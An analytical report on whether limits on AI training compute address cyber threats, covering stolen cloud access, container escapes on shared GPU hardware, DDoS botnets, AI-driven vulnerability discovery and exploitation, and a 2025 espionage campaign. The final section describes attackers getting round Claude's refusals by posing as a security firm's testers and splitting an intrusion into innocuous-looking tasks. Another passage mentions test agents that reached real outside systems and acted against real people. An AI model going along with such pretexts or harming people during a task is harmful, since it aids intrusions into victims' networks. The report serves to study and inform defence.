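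Stolen accounts are a poor way to train a large model, because neither the account's owner nor the provider could overlook the theft of a whole training cluster. The intruder in the thirty-hour case looked up how many ordinary servers the account was allowed to run, so he may have considered taking those too.

One possible connection between these thefts and training is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Two of the companies, OpenCode and CommandCode, attributed their break-ins to attempts at distillation. American companies have accused Chinese AI developers of the practice, and Read and McCarthy believe that it adds to the demand for stolen access. If it does, some foreign developers are indirectly paying for break-ins. But such developers want the American cloud for the answers of American models, and they could do the training itself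 on chips anywhere. Making chips harder to rent might even increase the demand for stolen access, since distillation saves computing power.

### A hostile customer on shared AI hardware

A customer who rents AI chips could be a danger to others on the same machines. A foreign intelligence service could rent part of an AI server, escape from its container and copy the weights of another tenant's model, getting the model without the expense of training it. This would be a reason to be careful about foreign customers even if none of them trained anything.

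A flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit showed in 2025 that the scenario is technically plausible. The toolkit connects containers to the AI chips in the host machine by running a helper program with high privileges on the host. The helper accepted settings from the customer's own container, so a malicious container could make the helper run the attacker's code and take over the machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warned that a hostile customer could then steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on the same hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Nvidia received the report of the flaw in May and announced a corrected version in July.

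A year later, some providers had still not installed the fix for the Nvidia flaw. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers used the flaw to escape from containers at several of them. The other weaknesses they found were also publicly known, some for more than three years.

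At one provider, researchers ran commands in a second tenant's area, which they also controlled for the test. Another tenant on that system was a company that serves open-weight models to the public, so an attacker might have read its users' queries or changed the answers. At another provider, an access key for a monitoring dashboard exposed activity data from every customer, including banks and the national intelligence agency of a large economy. The providers either confirmed that they had fixed the problems or let the researchers verify the repairs before publication.

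Better isolation reduces the danger considerably. On some of the vulnerable systems, the provider had put the containers inside a virtual machine, so the researchers gained control of the virtual machine but not the physical one. They did not try to break out further, so the test did not show how well this barrier would have held. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind around anything a customer runs, with powerful credentials kept outside it. In Cosmos DB, by contrast, the master key was within reach of the machines that ran customers' queries.

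Leading AI developers rent whole physical machines, often giving the cloud operator no more than read-only access. They don't share these machines with other customers, but they still share the network. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues could see 532 host names and connection points on the shared high-speed network, some of them belonging to other customers. Some network cards also contain a small computer whose software survives when the provider wipes the server for the next customer. A hostile customer renting a whole server could in principle tamper with that software, and the researchers found at least one machine on which the connection needed to do so was open.

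Because isolation sometimes fails, there is a reasonable case for keeping known adversaries off machines and networks that hold valuable weights, but that case has little to do with training. An attacker who wants to steal from other tenants is better off renting a cheap slice of a shared server than a training cluster, whose tenant usually has the machines to himself. He would never appear in reports on large training runs. An identity check at sign-up might deter him, unless he used a mule or a stolen account. Researchers carried out all the escapes described here without needing to train a model. Installing Nvidia's update and putting each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine would protect other tenants from a hostile neighbour of any nationality, including one using a stolen account.

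## Denial-of-service attacks: where the traffic comes from

A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a service with more traffic or work than it can handle, and the attacker doesn't need to break in. In a distributed attack (DDoS), many machines send the traffic at once. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal lists denial of service among the malicious uses of AI models, but these attacks rely on network capacity rather than the computing power needed for training. The largest recent attacks came mainly from hijacked televisions, cameras and routers.

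### Links, reflectors and requests

The crudest method is to fill the victim's internet link with a flood of junk data, which engineers measure in bits per second. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields about a fifth of the web from attacks, considers 100 million bits per second enough to overwhelm a server or website, and 100 billion enough to knock most unprotected data centres offline. Above one trillion (a terabit per second, or Tbps), a flood strains even major internet infrastructure. Data travels in packets, and routers and firewalls must process each one whatever its size, so an attacker can also overload this equipment with huge numbers of small packets. Engineers measure this kind of attack in packets per second.

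An attacker with little bandwidth can use other people's. In a reflection attack, he sends short queries to public servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their answers to the victim. The answers may be tens or hundreds of times as long as the queries, so the attacker supplies only a fraction of the traffic that fills the victim's link. He needs machines that can forge addresses. The infected devices in the Aisuru botnet, a network controlled by one operator, cannot forge addresses, according to NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026). Their traffic carries their real addresses, so an internet provider can trace it to the infected device.

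Attackers can also exhaust the application itself. Every search or log-in makes the server run code and perhaps consult a database, so a stream of ordinary-looking requests can tie up its processors even when the network link has spare capacity. In these attacks, requests per second matter more than bandwidth. The *European Cyber Report 2026 Mid Year* (2026), from Link11, another protection firm, describes an attack in two waves. The second had less than half the bandwidth of the first but slowed the service more because it contained more requests per second.

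### Rapid Reset: a flaw in place of a larger botnet

In August 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, to make requests using very few resources. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel those it no longer needs. Servers limited how many requests could be open at once, but cancelled requests no longer counted towards the limit. The attackers repeatedly sent requests and immediately cancelled them, but the server still had to start processing each one.

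The technique became known as Rapid Reset. Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks* gives a peak of 201 million requests per second, almost three times the previous record of 71 million. The botnet had about 20,000 machines, so each sent about 10,000 requests per second. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a December 2025 campaign that reached a similar rate, 205 million, with a botnet of one to four million devices. If all of them took part, each sent about 50 to 200 requests per second. Rapid Reset's advantage was temporary because software makers changed how servers treat cancelled requests.

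### The record floods of 2025

The largest denial-of-service attack that Cloudflare has reported took place in November 2025, peaked at 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds (The Hacker News, 2026). Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. Even if it had stayed at its peak throughout, it would have delivered only about 137 terabytes (31.4 × 35 ÷ 8), which would fit on a few shelves of hard drives.

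The record for the largest denial-of-service attack rose more than fourfold in six months. *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) reported an attack of 7.3 Tbps in May. Attacks of 11.5 Tbps in September and 29.7 Tbps in October followed. On 24 October, Microsoft blocked an attack on a single address in Australia. *Defending the cloud* (Whalen, 2025) put it at 15.72 Tbps and nearly 3.64 billion packets per second and called it the largest "ever observed in the cloud". Microsoft later told SecurityWeek that it meant the largest against its own cloud, Azure.

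Cloudflare reported no larger flood in the first nine months of 2026, but attacks above 1 Tbps are no longer rare. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 of them between July and September, down from 805 in the previous quarter. Most attacks are far smaller, with 98% in the third quarter below 1 Gbps, though even 1 Gbps is more than enough to take down an ordinary website.

### Home devices and cloud servers

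The 31.4 Tbps flood came from Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, which consisted largely of infected Android television boxes. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) estimates Aisuru's size at about 500,000 machines, whereas Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate one to four million. They also report that distributors rented out parts of the botnet for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

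Many of the devices were in American homes. In logs of an attack on 8 October 2025 that a network engineer shared with KrebsOnSecurity (2025), 11 of the 20 largest sources of traffic were American internet providers. AT&T's customers contributed the most. The same engineer had seen 500 billion bits per second leave Comcast's network alone, according to SC Media. Outgoing floods of this size can cut off the provider's other customers.

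Cloud servers contributed too, though nobody has published what share of the traffic in the record attacks came from them. The 11.5 Tbps attack at first seemed to come mostly from Google Cloud. Hackread's *Cloudflare Mitigates Largest Ever Recorded DDoS Attack at 11.5 Tbps* reports that Cloudflare then traced it to a mix of home devices and several cloud providers. The Aisuru botnet also included some virtual machines in public clouds.

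Cloudflare has also said that most DDoS attacks come from the addresses of cloud companies, naming DigitalOcean, Microsoft, Tencent, Oracle and Hetzner among the main sources. The apparent conflict with the evidence about home devices probably comes from the difference between counting attacks and measuring traffic. Aisuru descends from Mirai, a family of malicious software for connected devices. In the third quarter of 2025, Mirai-type botnets launched only about 2% of the network attacks that Yoachimik and Pacheco counted. A year later, Cloudflare attributed 46.5% of the network traffic it blocked to them. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but a few enormous botnet floods can easily carry more traffic than thousands of small attacks from rented servers.

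Rented servers are particularly useful for attacks that exhaust an application's resources. Link11 describes an attack on a defence contractor, mostly from cloud and hosting companies, in which just 73 addresses opened more than three million simultaneous sessions, too many per address for a home router to handle. Link11's chief executive, Jens-Philipp Jung, says attackers commonly rent such servers with stolen card details and use them for two to four weeks before the provider notices. Other attackers hack into other people's servers.

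Police have had some success against the botnets. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, which together had infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists video recorders, web cameras and routers as typical infected devices, and computers on the Defense Department's network among the targets. Very large attacks rose more than sixfold in the quarter immediately after the operation, then fell in the third quarter. Cloudflare suggests that the operation may explain the fall, but the timing makes that doubtful.

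The suspects do not appear to need a state's resources. In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa as the alleged operator of Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported. The site also found that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out infected devices as residential proxies. Experts told the site that a glut of such proxies was helping companies harvest data for AI projects. This connects botnets to AI development, but the companies harvesting data are renting home internet connections rather than chips.

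### How many machines a record flood takes

The number of machines an attacker needs is the total volume of traffic divided by what each machine can send. For hijacked devices, the attack on Azure gives a realistic figure of at most about 31 million bits per second (31 Mbps) on average, since it came from more than 500,000 addresses. Cloudflare equates a 12 Tbps flood with 56,075 typical American home connections, which implies a much higher 214 Mbps each. Attacks depend on upload speed, which is often much slower than the download speed for which 214 Mbps is plausible. For virtual machines, 1 and 10 billion bits per second (Gbps) are reasonable assumptions, depending on their size.

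| Sending machine | Traffic from each | Machines needed for 31.4 Tbps |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked device, at the average in the Azure attack | 31 Mbps | about 1,000,000 |
| Home connection, at Cloudflare's figure | 214 Mbps | about 147,000 |
| Virtual machine with a modest connection | 1 Gbps | 31,400 |
| Well-connected virtual machine | 10 Gbps | 3,140 |

In theory, a few thousand servers with fast connections could therefore send as much traffic as a million hijacked televisions. In practice, the attacker would have to acquire the servers through many accounts, and providers can limit or cut off a machine that suddenly sends at full speed to one address. Hijacked devices have slower connections, but their owners pay for them and rarely notice the hijacking.

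These attacks require little computation. A small virtual server performs roughly 10¹¹ operations per second, so 3,140 of them perform about 3 × 10¹⁴, less than a third of the rate of a single Nvidia H100. Even if servers with 10 Gbps connections were ten times as powerful, 3,140 of them would equal about three H100s. The training cluster described in President Biden's 2023 order would need about 100,000 H100s.

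A training cluster would also be a poor tool for flooding a victim with traffic. Its very fast links connect its machines to one another, but attack traffic has to leave through the data centre's internet connection, which has much less capacity. A flood would leave the cluster's expensive chips nearly idle, and the provider would almost certainly notice one of its largest customers attacking someone. Conversely, a million hijacked televisions cannot train a large model, because their home connections are far too slow.

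### What a large AI model could add

An AI model can't supply bandwidth for an attack, but it could help attackers choose targets, adjust their methods or infect more devices. It might also find another flaw like the one behind Rapid Reset.

The most concrete report of AI use comes from NETSCOUT. In 2025, a DDoS-for-hire service, which carries out attacks for paying customers, added a chatbot called QueryAI-1.0. NETSCOUT says a customer can ask this kind of assistant in plain language to take a site down during European business hours, for example. The assistant can then examine the target, choose the methods and suggest changes if an attempt fails. This would be a real help to customers who know nothing about networks.

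It is harder to tell how much difference this makes. NETSCOUT, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, lists what such an assistant can do, but not how many attacks one has guided or whether those attacks worked better than others. It also found a 219% increase in mentions of malicious AI tools on underground channels, but this counts mentions rather than attacks. It recorded about as many attacks in the second half of 2025 as in the first. Automated menus and scheduling had already made the services easy to use before they had chatbots. A service can also offer a chatbot without training its own model. NETSCOUT's other example is a scanning tool whose makers used ChatGPT to improve their code for exploiting a known flaw.

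AI would often have little time to adapt an attack while it is under way, because more than 90% of the network attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes. Simple programs already vary the traffic during an attack, and Aisuru's software randomised many details of its packets to evade filters. A model might be more useful for planning the next attempt, since Link11 saw several waves on 58% of the days when a customer came under attack. People already do this planning reasonably well. The hacktivist group Keymous launched over 30% of its attacks around 06:00 UTC, when the working day begins in North Africa and the Middle East, and NETSCOUT attributes this timing to human direction.

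AI could make botnets larger by finding new flaws in cheap devices, but operators already have plenty of old flaws to exploit. NETSCOUT saw botnets exploit router flaws catalogued in 2015 and 2017, and guess default passwords that device owners had never changed. New flaws still have some value to operators. An anonymous source cited by Cloudflare alleged that one of the three people behind the Aisuru botnet specialised in finding vulnerabilities.

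A new protocol flaw would probably help attackers most, because it could make a small botnet as disruptive as a very large one until server software was fixed. People found the HTTP/2 flaw in 2023 with no reported help from AI, but a model good at finding software flaws might find the next one. The case for including denial of service in the 2024 proposal therefore depends on vulnerability discovery, which the proposal lists separately.

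Denial of service is a better argument for the proposal's identity checks than for its reports on training runs. Attackers rent servers under false names to send floods of traffic, and providers with better records might catch some of them sooner. But NETSCOUT, Cloudflare and Link11 describe no attack that depended on a model the attacker had trained, and the known uses of AI need only access to an existing model. The Commerce Department could reasonably keep denial of service on its list as a precaution, in case a future model can run whole campaigns unaided. Such a model would almost certainly also be able to find vulnerabilities or deceive people, so the department would have grounds to ask about it even if denial of service were not on the list.

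## Automated discovery of software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend, such as reading other people's data or taking over the machine. The evidence for premise 3, that large AI models materially help attackers, is much stronger for finding vulnerabilities than for denial of service. By late 2026 the best models could find unknown flaws in widely used software, write code to exploit them and break into a simulated company network without human help. It is less clear how much this has helped attackers so far, because defenders use the same models and often got access to them first.

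### From a flaw to an attack

To attack through a software flaw, an attacker has to find it, confirm that it is real, build an exploit and use the exploit against a victim. Confirming a flaw usually means producing an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave. An exploit turns that misbehaviour into something the attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Building one is often the hardest step, because modern operating systems contain protections that defeat simple exploits. To use the exploit, the attacker must find machines running the faulty version of the program, and then usually move from the first compromised machine to wherever the valuable data is.

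Fuzzers automated much of the work of finding and confirming software faults long before language models. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs, such as millions of slightly damaged image files, and records every crash. Most also track which parts of the code each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. The fuzzer confirms each fault as it finds it, because it has the input that caused the crash. A programmer normally has to write a harness first, which is a small program that feeds the inputs to the part of the software under test.

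Fuzzers are best at finding memory errors in languages such as C, where a program can write past the end of the space it has reserved and crash. They are much worse at finding flaws that cause no crash, such as the missing check in Entra ID. They also work poorly on programs with strict input formats, because random changes rarely produce valid input.

Attackers have long had tools for the last step too. Scanning services list internet-connected machines that run a particular program, and collections of ready-made exploits let people with little skill use known flaws. Building a new exploit, however, remained mostly manual work for specialists.

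### How a language-model agent searches

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model bases its next step on that output. For vulnerability research, the tools might include code search, a debugger and a copy of the target program on an isolated machine.

Suppose the target program opens image files. The model reads the code and finds that the program multiplies an image's width by its height to calculate how much memory to reserve. It hypothesizes that the product of very large values would exceed the largest number the program can store, causing the program to reserve too little memory and write past the end. The model then writes a script to create such an image and opens it in the program. If the program rejects the file, the error message may reveal an earlier check on the width, and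 the model can look for a way around the check or drop the idea. If the program crashes, the crash report shows whether it crashed for the expected reason.

A fuzzer could need an enormous number of attempts to find the right width and height, whereas the model can work them out from the code. But a model can also misread the code and convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. Running the test removes many of these false alarms.

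Fuzzers and language models also work well together. A model can write starting inputs that get a fuzzer past a program's strict format checks, and a fuzzer can alter a model's failed attempt to trigger a flaw until it succeeds. All of this requires only inference, not a training run.

### Planted flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested such combinations in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The fullest analysis is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Seven finalist teams built systems that ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on queries to language models. The systems had to trigger and repair 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Most of the flaws were modelled on old ones.

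In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important open-source software, where they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

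The language models explain only part of the teams' results. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Its task was easier than that of the teams' systems, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a more complicated structure.

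The Java results therefore give a better idea of what the models added. Theori, whose system relied on language-model agents throughout, scored highest for triggering Java flaws. But a team that used language models mainly to supply its fuzzers with starting inputs came second for triggering flaws in C and Java combined, helped by breakdowns in some rival systems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that simply applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three overall.

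DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than finding flaws, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including a patch or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The presentation gives total spending of $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, which includes the cost of patching and of seven teams searching the same code. That is still cheap compared with what companies pay outsiders for reporting a single serious flaw, which can be hundreds of thousands of dollars.

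The challenge provides little evidence about attacks themselves, because teams had to make programs fail and then repair them, but did not have to build exploits or break into an actively defended network. The language models they used are also more than a year out of date.

### Unknown flaws in real software

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine inside most phones and browsers. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team of vulnerability researchers, built the agent. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had used clues from the company's threat analysts to find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. In August, Google listed 20 more flaws that the agent had found in open-source software.

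Anthropic's Mythos Preview increased the number of flaws found with AI from dozens to thousands. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the unreleased model through Project Glasswing. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. An earlier test with a Claude Opus model had found 22, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026).

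Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security researchers, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these serious flaws. Of those checked, they confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62.4%).

Few of the open-source flaws had been fixed by then. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's public dashboard as showing 1,596 flaws reported to the maintainers of open-source projects and 97 patched on 22 May. About five months after the launch, the dashboard listed 421 as patched. But Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out that the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202.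 Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim about the share of findings that are real, which was 91.4% by then, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This objection isn't conclusive, because the withdrawn findings were about 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, roughly the share that Anthropic's figure implies. But most of the rest were still waiting for a fix, and maintainers may yet reject some. The developer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos and found that one was a real vulnerability.

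The exaggerated severity ratings matter more for judging premise 3 than the low number of patches, because attackers can test the findings themselves and use whichever work, without a maintainer confirming or fixing anything. An unpatched flaw is also worth more to them than a patched one.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. R&D World reported that he has also said the security company Aisle reproduced Mythos's finds with older, cheaper public models. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it in a large program, so this comparison may overstate the older models' ability. But if Schneier is right, more attackers already have useful models, and the largest ones have less of an advantage.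 Anthropic itself says many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### Exploits and whole networks

Mythos Preview also built exploits, including one that worked against wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and so run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. wolfSSL's developers have since patched the flaw.

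OpenAI's models have made similar progress. The testing firm Irregular gave two of them a set of separate tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The perfect score suggests that these tasks are now too easy to measure further improvement.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test AI models on the later stages of an attack. A model starts with limited access and must get through the network to a goal. It can exploit weak settings and exposed passwords as well as software flaws, so the ranges measure hacking in general rather than vulnerability discovery alone.

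| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI had only one other range, Cooling Tower, when it published the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. The institute then built harder ones. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

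Zero Energy took five months to build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and AISI expected it to hold out for much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

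The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was watching the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. A real company might detect the intruder during those fifteen hours and shut it out. Irregular's results suggest this matters, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evasion, about the same as its predecessor. OpenAI switched off, or let AISI switch off, the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

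OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI set out these criteria before releasing Astra, and AISI said its results support the company's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. However, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The testers may mean different things by "hardened", but the disagreement shows that a good defence can still help.

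AISI warned that low-budget evaluations risk missing capabilities that appear when a model has more computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). During tests in 2026, models got into real outside systems, including in four cases that Anthropic disclosed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations.

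Progress has been so fast that any single result is out of date within months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

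### The race between exploits and patches

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, so the outcome depends heavily on who acts first. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but probably a short one. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and AISI has since found that the gap has narrowed. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest advances.

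After a vulnerability is discovered, a developer has to write a patch and users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw, then build an exploit for machines that have not been updated. AI can speed up both the comparison and the development of the exploit.

If a company takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 10 days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. To get back to 20 days of exposure, it would have to install the patch within 21 days.

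Two recent cases described in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a post from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), suggest how little time defenders may have. In August 2026, an operator with a few hundred AI agents took under four hours to go from an empty workspace to a first real break-in, using two flaws in the print-management program PaperCut that had been disclosed four days earlier. In October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, leaked early, and attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. The PHP case is not evidence that the attackers used AI, and faster patching could not have protected anyone before a patch existed.

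Patches take much longer. The serious flaws Mythos found in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. People who find flaws usually give the developer 90 days before publishing the details. Once a patch is released, the owner of each affected machine still has to install it.

Installing patches faster also carries risks. In November 2026, outages disrupted airlines, banks and workplaces, and experts and officials thought hurried patching was likely a major factor. Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, said that emergency patches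 change components "that everything else depends on", often without full testing. The director of national intelligence said there was no indication that the outages were related. The link to patching is therefore plausible but unproven in most cases.

There are several good arguments that defenders will gain. A developer can search its own code before release, with documentation and test systems that an outsider may lack. One good patch can remove a flaw for every user. Companies can also repair their own code quickly. Anthropic reported that in three weeks customers of its Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now at Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. AISI used models to search a test version of its own cloud platform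 and fixed several real problems that the models found.

The opposing argument is that attackers need only one unpatched flaw, and many people leave flaws unpatched for years, as the botnets of hijacked routers show. Finding flaws more effectively will not help the owner of an old router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Anthropic expects AI to make software far more secure eventually, but it accepts that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks".

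The number of flaws found is a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders are gaining the advantage. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or roughly 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of VulnCheck. This suggests that attackers were not short of flaws, so finding thousands more might not help them much. But if the main limit was building exploits, as the title of Ezra and Zhang's post suggests, a model that builds them cheaply could let attackers use a larger share of flaws. The effect on exploits may therefore matter more than the better-publicised effect on discovery.

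Both sides of the argument are probably right about different systems. Browsers that update themselves and cloud services that providers can repair centrally should become safer as models find their flaws. Old routers, neglected company servers and open-source projects run by a few volunteers may become easier to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar forecast to 2027, predicting a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

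### Strength of the evidence for premise 3

There is strong evidence that the most capable models can help an attacker find and exploit vulnerabilities. It comes from developers, a government institute and outside testers, and covers every step from reading code to moving across a network. Anthropic's figures for how many serious flaws Mythos found are open to doubt, but even the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed as high or critical severity by May is a large number. An attacker with a few hundred dollars and unrestricted access to such a model could attempt work that used to require a skilled team.

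There is less evidence about what attackers have gained in practice. The zero-day case that Google reported to Congress and the PaperCut campaign are direct evidence, but neither shows how much AI has increased the total number or severity of successful attacks. The tests also do not establish how well the models would do against defenders who notice them and respond, perhaps with AI of their own.

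The evidence is also weaker for the largest models than for AI in general. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly outperforms older models, but the agents in the PaperCut campaign compromised 395 organisations using a cheap open-weight model. For vulnerability discovery, premise 3 is true of the most capable models, but a model's size doesn't reliably indicate whether it is dangerous, because a much less capable model is enough to compromise victims who patch slowly.

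## Whether attackers need to train their own large model

An attacker can get an AI model in several ways, and training a large one from scratch is the slowest and most expensive. The agents in the PaperCut campaign ran on an open-weight model that somebody else had trained. Limits on training compute can only affect attackers who would train a model themselves or who depend on a developer that the limits hold back.

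### Six routes to a capable model

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so both take less compute. One example is V3, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's order. The compute figures below are for a model of this size.

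| Route | Compute the attacker needs | Known case | Do limits on training compute stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a hosted model | Almost none, because the provider runs it | Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | No |
| Download open weights | One or two servers with eight AI chips each | PaperCut campaign, 2026 | No, once the weights are public |
| Fine-tune open weights | About 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, 2023 | No, the amount is too small |
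| Distil a stronger model | About 7 × 10²² FLOP for 150 million answers | Chinese AI companies, 2026 | Partly |
| Steal weights | The same as for open weights | Leak of Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | No |
| Train from scratch | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more | AI companies, but no known hacking group | Yes |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on specialised data. The amount of fine-tuning in the table would take a single H100 about 15 hours at 40% of its peak speed, although a model this large needs several chips just to hold its weights. The distillation figure assumes 2,000 tokens per answer and leaves out the compute needed to first train the model that learns from the answers.

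### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers misusing Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

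The hackers built software that connected many copies of Claude to ordinary, mostly open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. A person entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers posed as employees of a security firm carrying out defensive tests.

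Claude then mapped the victim's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The human operators made the decisions at a few points, approving the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operator's share of that time was about 3 or 4%. This excludes the work of building the software, which probably took skilled people much longer.

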